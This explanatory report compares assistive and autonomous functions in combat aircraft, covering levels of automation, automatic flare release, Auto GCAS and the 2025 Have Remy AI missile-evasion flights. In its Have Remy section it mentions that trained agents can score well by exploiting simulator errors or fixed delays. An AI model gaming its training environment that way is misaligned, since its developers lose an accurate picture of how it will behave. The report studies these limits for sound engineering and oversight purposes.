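# Assistive and autonomous flight systems in combat aircraft, and the likely stages between them

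## What is the difference between assistance and autonomy in a combat aircraft?

Automation in aircraft began about a century ago with the Sperry gyroscopic autopilot, which kept an aeroplane steady without a hand on the controls. Modern fighters automate far more. The F-35 has over eight million lines of code, according to *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), a study by the office of the U.S. Air Force's chief scientist. Some of that code combines readings from different sensors and helps the pilot manage missiles and threats. Most such software supports a person who stays responsible for the flight. In some test aircraft and uncrewed jets, software now also chooses the manoeuvres.

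An assistance function is automation that informs or advises a pilot, or briefly acts for one, while the pilot keeps responsibility for the flight. Autonomy is the ability of a system to choose and carry out actions toward a set goal without a person directing each one. One aircraft contains many functions, and its designers automate each of them to a different degree. The same jet may pull itself away from the ground without a command from the pilot, as F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) do. It may also rank the enemy radars around it but leave the response to the pilot, and release a weapon only when the pilot presses a button. Classifying the whole jet as autonomous or not is therefore less useful than describing each function's level of automation, which is how much of that function the machine performs.

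In a 2012 study, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, defined autonomy as a capability that makes a particular action automatic or, within set boundaries, "self-governing". *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015) passed this definition on to the department's research community. The Federation of American Scientists' *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged* (2012) contrasted the board's definition with the popular idea of "computers making independent decisions and taking uncontrolled action". A drone with nobody aboard may still have very little autonomy if a pilot steers it from the ground.

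### Ten levels and four stages

The best-known way of grading automation comes from research on underwater vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people control the arms and sensors of such vehicles from a distance, and how much of that work a computer might take over. They proposed ten levels. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, restated them in the form that most writers now use, which runs roughly as follows:

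1. The computer gives no help, and the person does everything.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. It narrows the list to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always tells the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and tells the person only on request.
9. It acts, and decides for itself whether to tell the person.
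10. It decides and does everything, and takes no notice of the person.

For combat aircraft, the important boundary lies between levels 5 and 6. At level 5 (action by consent), the machine proposes an action and carries it out only if a person approves. At level 6 (action unless vetoed), the machine acts by itself unless a person stops it in time. If the pilot doesn't respond, the machine therefore acts at level 6 but not at level 5.

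The ten levels mostly describe who decides and who carries the decision out. They cover little of the earlier work of sensing something and identifying it. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore divided a task into four stages that designers can automate to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. A radar warning receiver, which detects and identifies enemy radars, does nearly all of the gathering and analysing and none of the choosing. A guided bomb that steers itself to a target the pilot picked mainly automates the last stage. A single number for each device would hide that difference. Parasuraman and colleagues argue that the choice of stage matters because automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity".

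### Levels in the fighter cockpit

McDaniel's *Rules for Fighter Cockpit Automation* had applied levels of automation to fighters more than a decade earlier. McDaniel, who worked at a US Air Force medical research laboratory in Ohio, thought the fighter was the hardest case for a designer because it was probably the most complex machine ever built for a single operator, and the fighting part of a mission lasts only seconds. Sheridan's levels seemed too narrow because they covered little besides decisions. McDaniel wanted designers to settle, for each function separately, who perceives, who prioritises, who proposes, who consents, who delays and who carries out the action. The pilot in command delegates authority to the machine and can take it back at will.

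At level 0 of the resulting scale, the pilot does everything, and above it are ten levels of delegation. At level 1 the machine amplifies the pilot's own inputs, as flight-control computers do. At level 2 it supplies processed information or suggestions. At level 5 it stops until the pilot picks from a list, at level 6 it waits indefinitely for a "GO", and at level 7 it announces an action, waits a fixed time and then goes ahead. An ordinary autopilot is at level 8, because the pilot can adjust it while it runs. A level 10 function needs neither monitoring nor a response, but the pilot may still switch it off, which distinguishes McDaniel's top level from that of the undersea scale.

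The order of the levels is not perfectly consistent because the scale mixes how much authority the pilot gives up with how much effort the pilot still has to make. A function at level 3 keeps running unless the pilot interrupts it, while one at level 6 stops and waits, so a function at a lower level can do more without prompting.

McDaniel's main rule was that high levels of automation suit functions that are highly reliable and not very critical. If a critical function sometimes fails, the pilot has to watch it. McDaniel estimated that a pilot who watches continuously can step in after about one second, but one who is busy with another task needs several seconds to notice the fault, find out what has failed and rebuild a picture of the situation. At low altitude the aircraft may not survive that long. McDaniel's example was the terrain-following equipment of the day, which flew an aircraft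 fast and low over the ground but could not detect towers and wires. Pilots could use it only in clear daylight and had to keep looking out for obstacles, so it was useful but freed none of their attention. McDaniel also required the pilot to give informed consent before any weapon fires, whatever else a designer automates.

### A missile warning at each level

Suppose an aircraft has missile-warning sensors and a dispenser of flares, which burn hot enough to draw a heat-seeking missile away. Its designers could automate the response to a missile in at least six ways. The level numbers below are approximate matches.

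| What the aircraft does | If the pilot does nothing | Sheridan and Verplank | McDaniel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displays the missile's direction | No flares | 1 | 2 |
| Ranks two missiles by time to impact | No flares | 1 | 2 |
| Recommends a flare pattern | No flares | 4 | 2 |
| Prepares the pattern and waits for approval | No flares | 5 | 6 |
| Counts down and releases unless the pilot cancels | Flares | 6 | 7 |
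| Releases at once and reports it | Flares | 7 | 9 or 10 |

Displaying information and ranking it get the same rating on both scales, although ranking takes much more computation and influences what the pilot pays attention to first. The four stages do distinguish them, because displaying counts as gathering information and ranking counts as analysing it.

Equipment in service already covers much of this range. Symetrics' *AN/ALE-47 CMDS*, a maker's brochure for a widely used dispenser of flares and chaff (strips that confuse radar), describes how the crew and the dispenser divide the work in each mode. In manual mode, the crew decides when decoys are needed, selects a preprogrammed response and releases it. In semi-automatic mode, the dispenser analyses the threat, selects the type, number, sequence and timing of the decoys, and waits for the crew's consent. In fully automatic mode, it does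 the same analysis and selection, then releases the decoys without the crew's consent. The brochure describes no mode between these two in which the dispenser releases decoys after a countdown unless the crew vetoes it.

The US Navy's F/A-18 fighter carries this dispenser, and BAE Systems' *ALE-47 Airborne Countermeasures Dispenser System* reports a total of more than 4,000 systems on 37 types of platform in 30 countries. BAE Systems also claims that the automatic mode gives the most protection, but offers no figures. A mode's name is a poor guide to what it does. The US Army's manual for the Chinook helicopter, *TM 1-1520-240-10*, describes the dispenser's semi-automatic and automatic settings in the same words. Both allow it to release decoys "without operator action", so the semi-automatic setting does not require the pilot's consent.

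Laser jammers belong at the top of the table. JED's *Big picture solutions for large aircraft protection* (2023) lists C-17 and C-130 transports, KC-46 tankers and P-8 patrol aircraft among the many types that carry LAIRCM, a system that detects the seeker of an incoming missile and automatically points a jamming laser at it. A related system for Navy and Marine Corps helicopters notifies the crew and starts jamming by itself, according to *DAIRCM* (2019), an assessment by DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office. Preliminary tests indicated that it could defeat shoulder-fired and vehicle-launched missiles.

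Missile defence seems to conflict with McDaniel's rule, because few functions are more critical, yet crews let machines run it at the highest levels of automation. But "critical" covers both the harm of failing to act and the harm of acting wrongly. Releasing a flare too late can destroy the aircraft and kill everyone in it, while releasing one needlessly wastes a flare and perhaps shows an enemy where the aircraft is. When delay is fatal and a false alarm does little harm, automatic action makes sense even with an imperfect sensor. Weapon release is different, because a needless missile may kill someone the pilot never meant to attack.

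### In the loop, on the loop, and in time

Military writers usually describe the pilot's role as either a human in the loop, who must approve each action, or a human on the loop, who watches and can intervene. Caitlin Lee, Jesse Breau and Keeley Erhardt, writing in Aerospace America, applied these terms to the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the uncrewed jets that the US Air Force plans to fly beside its crewed fighters. They wrote that a drone on passive surveillance might need only a person on the loop, while one with air-to-air missiles will need a person in the loop to approve each release. They expected crews to adjust a drone's autonomy according to how much the mission commander trusts it, so the same aircraft could be under either arrangement on different days.

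Each phrase combines three things that can vary separately: who acts, who can stop the action, and how much time that person has. In the last two rows of the table the machine acts, but only the countdown gives the pilot a chance to prevent the release. Actions also differ in whether they can be reversed, since a pilot can switch off a jamming laser a moment after it starts but cannot call back a flare. The person who can stop an action may also be in another aircraft or at a ground station, and can then stop it only while the radio link works.

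Time is the easiest of the three to overlook. In an invented example, the sensors detect a missile five seconds before impact, and flares work only if they leave the aircraft at least two seconds before impact, so there are three seconds to decide. Under action by consent, a pilot who is watching the display approves the flares in about a second, if McDaniel's estimate for stepping in applies here, and they leave in time. A pilot who is busy elsewhere takes several seconds and may lose the aircraft. If the system instead releases the flares after a one-second countdown unless the pilot cancels, they leave in time whether or not the pilot is watching, but an attentive pilot can barely cancel them and a busy one effectively can't. A three-second countdown gives the attentive pilot enough time to cancel but leaves no time to spare. No setting gives a busy pilot time to decide and still releases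 the flares in time.

Several of McDaniel's sixteen rules deal with this. The cockpit should show how much time remains before a delayed action. A manual override should always be available and, for a critical function, should take a single movement. After an override, the function should hold a safe or neutral state until the pilot has actually taken control. Silence needs a separate rule, because a silent pilot may be unconscious. An unconscious pilot would block every action under a consent rule and permit every action under a veto rule. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an article for the NATO-accredited Joint Air Power Competence Centre, the Spanish fighter pilot Rafael Ichaso asks whether software should be free to use weapons when the pilot is unconscious. McDaniel's partial answer was that an automatic function may take over from an incapacitated pilot only after it has queried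 the pilot and received no reply.

### Fixed rules, learned behaviour and autonomy

How software gets its behaviour is a separate question. With fixed-rule automation, engineers write down the conditions and the responses, such as releasing a particular pattern of countermeasures when a sensor detects a certain kind of missile approaching from behind. An AI agent, software that chooses an aircraft's manoeuvres or tasks, usually gets its behaviour from training in simulation. The common method is reinforcement learning, in which the program tries actions in a simulated fight, receives rewards and penalties, and adjusts itself so that actions that led to rewards become more likely. Learning is slow when the only reward comes at the end of a fight, so developers often add smaller rewards along the way, for instance for getting behind the opponent. This is called reward shaping. Developers can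 also use supervised learning, which trains software on labelled examples, to teach it to tell hostile aircraft from friendly ones in sensor data.

Autonomy is separate from whether software is programmed by hand or learned. The Army's MQ-1C Gray Eagle drone takes off and lands by itself, which Lee, Breau and Erhardt gave as an example of behaviour that engineers can program in advance without any AI. A trained network, by contrast, might only label a radar contact "probably hostile" and leave everything else to the pilot. McDaniel made the general point before learned agents were a practical prospect. If a machine offers the pilot five options, artificial intelligence may have computed them in flight, a designer may have stored them years ago, or the pilot may have typed them in before take-off. The level of automation is the same in each case because it depends on how pilot and machine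 interact.

Engineers can read a fixed rule and predict what it will do, but they cannot write one for every situation. Automation therefore works well in the conditions its designers foresaw and needs a person in others, a limitation the U.S. Air Force study calls brittleness. A system that learns could handle a wider range of conditions, but its behaviour would be harder to understand and verify.

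A system gains autonomy as people give it a broader goal, more kinds of choice in pursuing that goal, and longer stretches without instruction. A high level of automation alone does not make it autonomous. A flare dispenser in automatic mode acts without the pilot's approval, but it has one small job that lasts a few seconds, and the pilot flies the aircraft and commands everything else. Auto GCAS is similar, so both are assistance functions in the sense used here, although the Air Force study gives Auto GCAS as its example of "full autonomy" over a function. An uncrewed jet ordered to patrol an area and report what it finds has more autonomy than the dispenser, even if it needs permission for several of its actions.

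### The objection to levels

The Defense Science Board's 2012 study recommended that the Pentagon abandon its efforts to define levels of autonomy and develop a broader framework instead. The main complaint among researchers is that levels divide a fixed amount of work between person and machine, and leave out how each depends on what the other is doing.

McDaniel described an accident in a B-1A bomber, which had a system that moved fuel between tanks to keep the aircraft balanced as its wings swept forward or back. The pilot had forgotten that the system was in manual mode, and the cockpit did not make this clear enough. When the wings moved forward, the centre of gravity was too far back. A second automatic system, which steadied the aircraft, masked the worsening handling until recovery was impossible, and one crew member died. Giving each system its own level of automation would have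 described both accurately, but would not have warned anyone that one was hiding the failure of the other.

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning argued against using levels of automation as a basis for prediction. They were replying to David Kaber, who defended the approach but admitted that experiments on it disagree. A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies had found regular effects of the degree of automation on performance, but only four of those studies used participants other than students. Jamieson and Skraaning examined those four separately and added their own experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators. Across the five studies, more automation went with better routine performance of the main task in one (airline pilots in a full simulator), went with worse performance in another (military personnel working outside their specialism),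 and made no consistent difference in the other three. This is too little evidence to show that levels never predict anything, but it does show that results from students after a few hours of training may not carry over to a cockpit.

Jamieson and Skraaning cite a US Federal Aviation Administration working group, which reported that several airlines had taught their pilots a strict hierarchy of automation levels and later dropped it. The airlines found it impractical because pilots switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and flight-management computer on and off independently, and the combinations do not follow a single order from low to high automation.

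Kaber replied that levels are handy and that designers have nothing better. Jamieson and Skraaning considered this a poor reason to keep a theory that predicts badly, and they seem to be right about its predictions. Even the claim that particular stages have particular effects is unsettled. The Air Force study, drawing on earlier research, concluded that automating the choice of action raises a person's workload, while help with gathering and analysing information improves how well person and machine perform together. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, an experiment on a dynamic control task, automating the choice lowered workload and improved people's grasp of the situation. Performance was worse when person and machine generated the options together than when either did so alone.

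The criticism applies less to levels when they are used as a vocabulary. "Action by consent" means precisely that a flare dispenser releases flares only if the pilot approves, and an engineer, a pilot and a lawyer can all use the phrase without agreeing on a theory of human performance. The phrase doesn't specify whether the pilot can check the warning before approving. If the alarm is the only evidence of a missile, the pilot's consent depends entirely on the sensor that triggered the alarm.

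## When should an aircraft take the controls from its pilot?

Software can take an aircraft's controls from the pilot for a few seconds and then give them back. US fighters in service do this to avoid hitting the ground, and in 2025 a test jet did it to evade simulated missiles. The argument for both functions is that the pilot may be unconscious, disoriented or too slow. A rule for when to take over is much easier to write for avoiding the ground, because the ground is fixed and mapped. A missile moves, sensors may miss it, and missile warnings are sometimes false.

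In military aviation, controlled flight into terrain means that a working aircraft hits the ground because its pilot did not notice the danger or could not respond. A hard turn may have drained blood from the pilot's brain, or the pilot may have lost track of which way is up, stared too long at a target, or had too much to do. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) attributes about half of all F-16 losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to collisions with the ground.

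Engineers first tried warnings. These have saved lives, according to FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, but the accident rate per flight hour did not change as more warning systems arrived, AFRL programme manager Amy Burns told Air & Space Forces Magazine. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) explain why in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*: false alarms teach pilots to distrust warnings, an unconscious or disoriented pilot cannot respond to one, and a pilot who does respond may misread it or fly the escape badly. An automatic recovery doesn't depend on the pilot's response, but its false alarms do more than annoy the pilot. A needless pull-up can ruin an attack or break up a close formation.

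### How Auto GCAS works

Work on Auto GCAS began in 1984. The first version used a radar altimeter to measure height above the ground, and from about 1990 engineers replaced this with a digital terrain map. Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, divide its operation into five steps, which run roughly as follows:

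1. The system finds the aircraft's position over the terrain map.
2. It predicts the path the aircraft would fly in an automatic recovery.
3. It builds a profile of the nearby ground from the map.
4. It keeps comparing the predicted path with that profile.
5. When the path touches the profile, an autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g, or five times normal weight. Once the aircraft is clear of the terrain, the system returns control to the pilot.

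The system therefore does not treat a jet diving at a mountain as in danger while a recovery would still clear the mountain. The height a jet needs to recover depends heavily on how it is flying. For example, a hypothetical jet flying at 250 metres a second (about 490 knots) that can immediately pull 5 g would lose about 210 metres levelling out from a 30-degree dive and about 750 metres from a 60-degree dive. In level flight over flat ground, it would lose no height, however low it was. No single altitude would work as a trigger, because one high enough for the steep dive would interrupt every low-level mission.

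Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes how a student F-16 pilot lost consciousness over Arizona in May 2016 after pulling more than 8 g in a training fight. The jet fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet in seconds, while the instructor, Major Luke O'Sullivan, repeatedly radioed "recover" from another aircraft. Auto GCAS rolled the jet upright and pulled it out of the dive.

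*Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* (Thuloweit) gives the student's own account. After waking to the instructor's voice, the student was confused for about a second, saw the ground coming up fast and started to pull. By then the automatic recovery had begun, and the student's pull added to it. O'Sullivan could not tell at first whether the student or the system had saved the aircraft, and learned the answer from the head-up display recording.

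### Why it waits until the last moment

Auto GCAS has three requirements, in order of priority. The first is to do no harm, which means the system must not make the aircraft lose control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger. The second is not to impede the pilot, who must remain free to fly low, attack ground targets, dogfight and hold close formation. The third is to prevent collisions.

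Ranking the system's purpose last determines what it does when in doubt. If it cannot verify the aircraft's attitude from its sensors, it switches itself off, because a recovery based on a wrong attitude reading could fly the jet into the ground. The second requirement matters because pilots can turn Auto GCAS off. *Automatic Aircraft Collision Avoidance Algorithm Design for Fighter Aircraft* (Turner, Lehmann and colleagues, 2012) likewise argues, for a related system, that partial protection pilots will use is better than complete protection they reject.

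To find out what pilots would tolerate, the developers ran flight tests with Sweden in 1997. Pilots flew towards terrain under different conditions and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety at that moment, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. Niedober and colleagues report that the results fitted one rule, under which an automatic recovery is acceptable if it is aggressive and begins no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it would still clear the ground. Earlier work had defined nuisance recoveries by height above the ground. A rule based on time can apply to any aircraft, because the predicted recovery already accounts for how well that aircraft climbs and turns.

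The engineers' whole margin for error has to fit within the same 1.5 seconds. In the 60-degree dive above, the jet descends about 325 metres in that time. The map may be slightly wrong, the navigation may drift, and the jet may respond more slowly than the computer's model predicts. The system has to take over early enough to allow for all three errors at once, but not so early that it annoys the pilot.

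A system that intervenes late makes few false interventions because the pilot has time to act first. An alert pilot who is diving on purpose will nearly always pull up before the limit, so the system does not intervene. When it does, the pilot is most likely unaware of the danger. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) turns late intervention into a mathematical requirement that at least one control input reach its maximum allowed value between the start of the recovery and the closest approach to the ground. If the aircraft clears the ground without any input reaching its maximum, the recovery began too early.

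A late recovery also leaves little room for the pilot to overrule it. McDaniel's rules for fighter cockpits called for a manual override at all times, and the Auto GCAS test team at first provided one. NLR's *Increasing implementation of Auto Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto-GCAS on civilian airliners)* recounts how testing and talks with F-22 test pilots changed the team's mind. The engineer Mark Skoog said that even the slightest override in the wrong direction took the aircraft below its altitude floor, and that small errors in a hard pull-up lost hundreds of feet. The system in service does have an override, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. The override protects the pilot against a faulty recovery, but a disoriented pilot could use it to push the nose back down, with no height left to correct the mistake.

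### What it has prevented and what it cannot

According to Shapiro, AFRL finished testing Auto GCAS in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure. The system entered service on F-16s in 2014. AFRL's most recent datable count is 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved, with the latest save in July 2020. AFRL's undated *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, gives the highest count, 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, also undated.

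Counting an event as a save requires a judgement about what would have happened without the system. The Arizona student, for instance, woke up and pulled, but very likely, though not certainly, too late to have avoided the ground on his own. The accident record is better evidence. F-16s with Auto GCAS had no controlled flight into terrain in more than eight years after its installation, according to the FAA VAIL Project, which works on open-source versions for other aircraft. Earlier warning systems had not changed the rate of these crashes.

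The system's future had already depended on accident rates once. Pete Mapes, an Air Force pilot and physician, reviewed the programme in 2003 after the Air Force had halted it. He told Shapiro that the earlier analysis had "no denominators", meaning that it counted accidents but not hours flown. When Mapes included the hours, he found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft came from pilots reacting too slowly or being incapacitated, not from combat or mechanical failure. Some resistance to the system was unrelated to data. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, by Koltai, Ho and colleagues, reports that some people in the Air Force believed good pilots don't fly into the ground and so don't need such a system.

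AFRL says Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of these fatal crashes. Lyons and colleagues describe that figure as the upper end of what engineers designed the system to prevent, judging by past accidents, so it is not a success rate from service. Auto GCAS depends on GPS and the terrain database, and it gives no protection when it is off or has switched itself off because its sensor readings conflict. Edwards AFB reports that pilots have a checklist item to make sure it is on. The system cannot help a jet that has lost the engine power or control it needs to climb away, and it does not prevent collisions with other aircraft.

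Some combat aircraft still don't have Auto GCAS. Older F-16s have analogue flight-control computers, which need extra digital cards to run the software. The F-35 received Auto GCAS in 2019, and its programme office expects the system to prevent more than 26 ground collisions over the fleet's life. Aviation Week reported in September 2026 that the US Navy was about to start fitting it to its Super Hornet fighters and Growler jamming aircraft.

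### Do pilots trust it?

Koltai and colleagues asked 15 experimental test pilots who had flown with Auto GCAS for the highest level of automation they would accept from it on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Sixty-four percent chose level 7, at which the machine acts and then tells the person. Those with the least experience of the system gave the lowest answers. Eleven pilots also drew how their trust compared with what the system could do. They had trusted it too little at first. With experience, their trust came close to matching the system's ability but stayed slightly below it.

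Lyons and colleagues interviewed test pilots and found that the main reason for this trust was the absence of false alarms. The pilots also liked the manoeuvre, a roll to wings-level followed by a 5 g pull, because they had been trained to do the same. A third reason was a pair of chevrons on the head-up display, which move towards each other as the ground gets closer and meet when the recovery starts, so the pilot knows when to expect it.

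Test pilots disagreed about whether the chevrons should be on by default. The chevrons let a pilot recover before the system does, but they also show exactly how much lower the pilot can go. Three of the 15 pilots in the study by Koltai and colleagues thought Auto GCAS would change the way people fly, and one admitted flying lower "more comfortably" with it. This is a drawback if it becomes common, because a pilot who routinely flies closer to the ground relies more often on a system that doesn't prevent every crash.

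Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that test pilots who worked on a system may also judge it more kindly than others would. A field study of ordinary F-16 pilots provides a check on this. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports the first year's results from what Wright-Patterson AFB's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* describes as a four-year project. Most of these pilots accepted the system and trusted it about as much as it deserved. They trusted it more when it saved lives, and when something went wrong they tended to blame the hardware. They didn't think an activation damaged a pilot's reputation, which the researchers had not expected. The chevrons again appeared able to change how people fly. Any such change caused no ground collisions in the eight years that the FAA VAIL Project describes.

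### Avoiding another aircraft

Mid-air collisions account for about 24 percent of F-16 losses, according to AFRL. The Automatic Air Collision Avoidance System (Auto ACAS) applies the same three priorities to preventing them. Turner and colleagues describe a version in which each jet predicts where several possible escape manoeuvres would take it over the next 4.5 seconds and shares its predictions with other jets by data link. The software picks the combination that best separates the aircraft. It acts only when the pilots can no longer avoid the collision themselves, and most of its manoeuvres last two or three seconds.

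Pilots in training fights fly close to each other on purpose, so the system again has to act late. Typical training rules keep aircraft at least 500 feet apart. To avoid needless interventions, the software must wait until even a hard escape maneuver would not keep them 500 feet apart, but it must still act in time to prevent a collision. It stays inactive when aircraft fly in close formation.

Another aircraft is less predictable than the ground because a pilot is flying it. If the other jet has the same system, it shares its own planned escape maneuver. If not, the software extrapolates the jet's path from radar or position reports and allows for the greater uncertainty. A combined system, Auto ICAS, avoids both the ground and other aircraft, and did well in flight tests in 2017. Before further tests planned for the F-35 in 2022, AFRL said the only technical obstacle to putting Auto ICAS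 into service was that fighters lacked a suitable fast, encrypted data link. The designers of Auto ACAS had limited their task to training, where most mid-air collisions happen and the other aircraft, unlike an incoming missile, can cooperate.

### Have Remy

In 2025 students at the US Air Force Test Pilot School worked with Skunk Works, Lockheed Martin's advanced-projects division, on AI agents that fly a jet away from missiles. The project, Have Remy, used the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that software can fly with a crew aboard. The aircraft had already flown dogfights under AI control. Participants told Aerospace America that the project was meant to develop a method for training and evaluating such agents.

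Lockheed Martin first developed dozens of agents and trained them in simplified simulations with randomised conditions, a technique called domain randomisation. It addresses a common weakness of learned behaviour. If a simulated jet always starts to roll 50 milliseconds after a command, an agent may learn to time its manoeuvres to that delay, and every manoeuvre will come late in a real jet that takes 100 milliseconds. Domain randomisation changes such values from one simulated flight to the next, so the agent has to maximise its average reward over a range of slightly different aircraft and situations. The real aircraft should fall somewhere within that range, a hope that James Wang, a flight test engineer on the project, expressed in much the same terms.

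An agent trained to handle any delay from 20 to 150 milliseconds may fly less precisely than one tuned to the true delay. It also gets no practice with effects that the developers left out of the simulator.

The best agents moved from low- to medium- and then high-fidelity simulations. A simple simulation runs fast enough for agents to practise an enormous amount, and Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) mentions billions of simulated missions. But an agent can do well in a crude simulator by exploiting its errors, and a more realistic simulator is more likely to reveal this. At the last stage, the students sat in a simulator cockpit and watched the manoeuvres they expected to experience in the air.

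At least five agents flew the real aircraft, in about six flights over Edwards Air Force Base in California in the autumn of 2025. Students loaded the agents onto a tablet and connected it to the X-62A. The crew took off by hand, chose an agent and a scenario, and pressed "go". The agent then flew the jet in response to a simulated missile. The run ended when the jet evaded the missile, was hit by it, or exceeded a safety limit. The crew then took back the controls. Lockheed Martin counts over 100 test points, which are single planned runs or conditions.

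The Air Force's missile-evasion flights were meant to measure sim-to-real transfer, or how well behaviour learned in simulation holds up in a real aircraft. They were not meant to test whether the agents could avoid every missile, and some scenarios gave the jet no chance of escape. Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* presented the flights as a successful evasion, which is a stronger claim than the participants made. The results do not provide a survival rate against real missiles. Everyone whom Aerospace America interviewed agreed that the behaviour had transferred, and Lockheed Martin calls the transfer "robust", but its announcement includes no figure for how closely flight matched simulation. The project also tried out software that monitors this match during flight.

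The simulated missile also left out the problem of detection. Have Remy therefore tested whether an agent can fly the jet once it has a warning. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) shows why testers might want to leave detection out. It describes an uncrewed aircraft that had trouble keeping a moving target in view, so its developers could not tell whether failures came from the controller or the sensing. When they gave it a virtual target, it flew much as it had in simulation, which indicated that the remaining trouble lay outside the controller.

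The X-62A gained real sensors more recently. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, listed the lack of them as one of the aircraft's limitations. *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with mission systems upgrades* (Kohler, 2026) reported that agents on the X-62A used live infrared data to intercept another aircraft in April 2026, which is a different task from detecting a missile in time.

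Most of the agents' manoeuvres looked familiar to Young Wu, a fighter pilot on the project, but some did not. Wang was in the front seat when an agent began a left turn. A pilot would have banked left and pulled, but the agent banked right and pushed. This also turned the jet left, but in an outside turn that lifted the crew from their seats and ended in a dive. Wang called the flight "extremely nauseating". Pulling presses a pilot into the seat and drains blood from the head. People tolerate much less of the force from pushing, which sends blood towards the head. The two turns may be equally good for software that has learned only to avoid missiles. It will reliably select the one a pilot can bear only if its training penalises the other or a limit rules it out.

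### Why a missile is harder than the ground

Flare dispensers have long had manual, semi-automatic and automatic modes. Designers could give missile evasion similar modes, in which the aircraft suggests a manoeuvre, flies it after the pilot approves, or flies it immediately. Only the automatic mode would help an unconscious pilot. But The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) lists high-g manoeuvres alongside decoys and jamming as parts of missile evasion, and a needless high-g manoeuvre does much more harm than a needless flare.

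How often an aircraft would evade needlessly depends on how often its missile warnings are false. Suppose, as an invented example, that a sensor gives one false alarm every 10 flight hours and a real missile comes once every 1,000. There would be 100 false alarms for each real missile, so about 99 percent of automatic evasions would be needless, and in peacetime all of them would be. A pilot could reduce the problem by turning on automatic evasion only in dangerous airspace, but would then be consenting in advance to manoeuvres without seeing the warnings that trigger them.

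Auto GCAS avoids false alarms by waiting until the last moment, which works because a recovery then is as good as an earlier one. Waiting is much more dangerous with a missile. *Learning-Based Multi-Stage Strategy for a Fixed-Wing Aircraft to Evade a Missile* (Niu, Zhou and Xiong, 2025) states that modern missiles are increasingly difficult to detect until they are close. In its simulations, the aircraft escaped more often when it detected the missile farther away. An evasion system that waited to be sure would therefore lose some aircraft it could have saved by acting earlier. I think this is the most important difference between the two functions, because pilots accepted Auto GCAS on the basis that it waits.

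The pilot's body also limits how hard an aircraft can manoeuvre after taking control. Auto GCAS flies one moderate manoeuvre that every pilot knows, and its 5 g pull is much gentler than the turn in which the Arizona student blacked out. An agent that pulled as hard as the jet allows could cause the kind of blackout Auto GCAS exists to deal with if the pilot had not braced. Niu and colleagues consider earlier learned methods unconvincing for crewed aircraft facing modern missiles. Engineers can add a separate safety filter to keep an agent within limits. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that one such filter completed all 14 of its test points on the X-62A in September 2024, including some in which the pilot deliberately pushed against the limits. Tighter limits protect the pilot but leave the agent fewer ways to escape. This trade-off disappears when no pilot is aboard, and OJ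 Sanchez, the head of Skunk Works, told Defense One that the technology could serve either in an uncrewed aircraft or as an aid to pilots.

Evasion can also conflict with the mission. Auto GCAS avoids this conflict because a jet about to hit the ground cannot complete its mission anyway. A pilot under missile attack may have good reasons to hold course for another few seconds, such as a wingman close by or a second threat on the side where the agent would turn. Software that receives information only about the missile cannot factor these in, and it could turn the jet towards a hillside. The engineers who combined ground and air collision avoidance had to make the air-to-air part account for terrain, and an evasion function would have to account for both terrain and other aircraft. Someone would also have to decide in advance which function takes priority when they command opposite manoeuvres.

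Finally, the opponent can adapt. Auto GCAS can fly the same roll and pull every time, and public knowledge of how it works does no harm. But an enemy who learned how an evasion agent responds could design missiles to exploit that response, or trigger false warnings to make jets abandon an attack without having to fire at them. Randomised training prepares an agent for variations that its developers thought of, which may not include the next missile. Simulated tests have the same limitation, because a computer model of the missile determines whether the jet survives, and the result is only as accurate as that model. By contrast, 1,670 successful pull-ups are direct evidence about Auto GCAS, because the ground is the same in a test flight as in combat.

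## How well can machines rank threats and recommend tactics?

The Have Remy agents were given a missile warning and only had to fly the jet. In combat, software must first work out from sensor readings what is nearby and how dangerous it is before it can suggest what to do. It does this much faster than people, but its accuracy depends on the sensor data and on how many nearby objects are harmless. The most detailed published comparisons with people come from US Air Force experiments in 2025, in which military staff planned simulated battles at desks.

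### From sensor readings to a recommendation

To rank threats and recommend tactics, software first combines sensor readings into tracks, which are running estimates of where each object is and how it is moving. It then identifies each object, scores how dangerous it is, and proposes a response.

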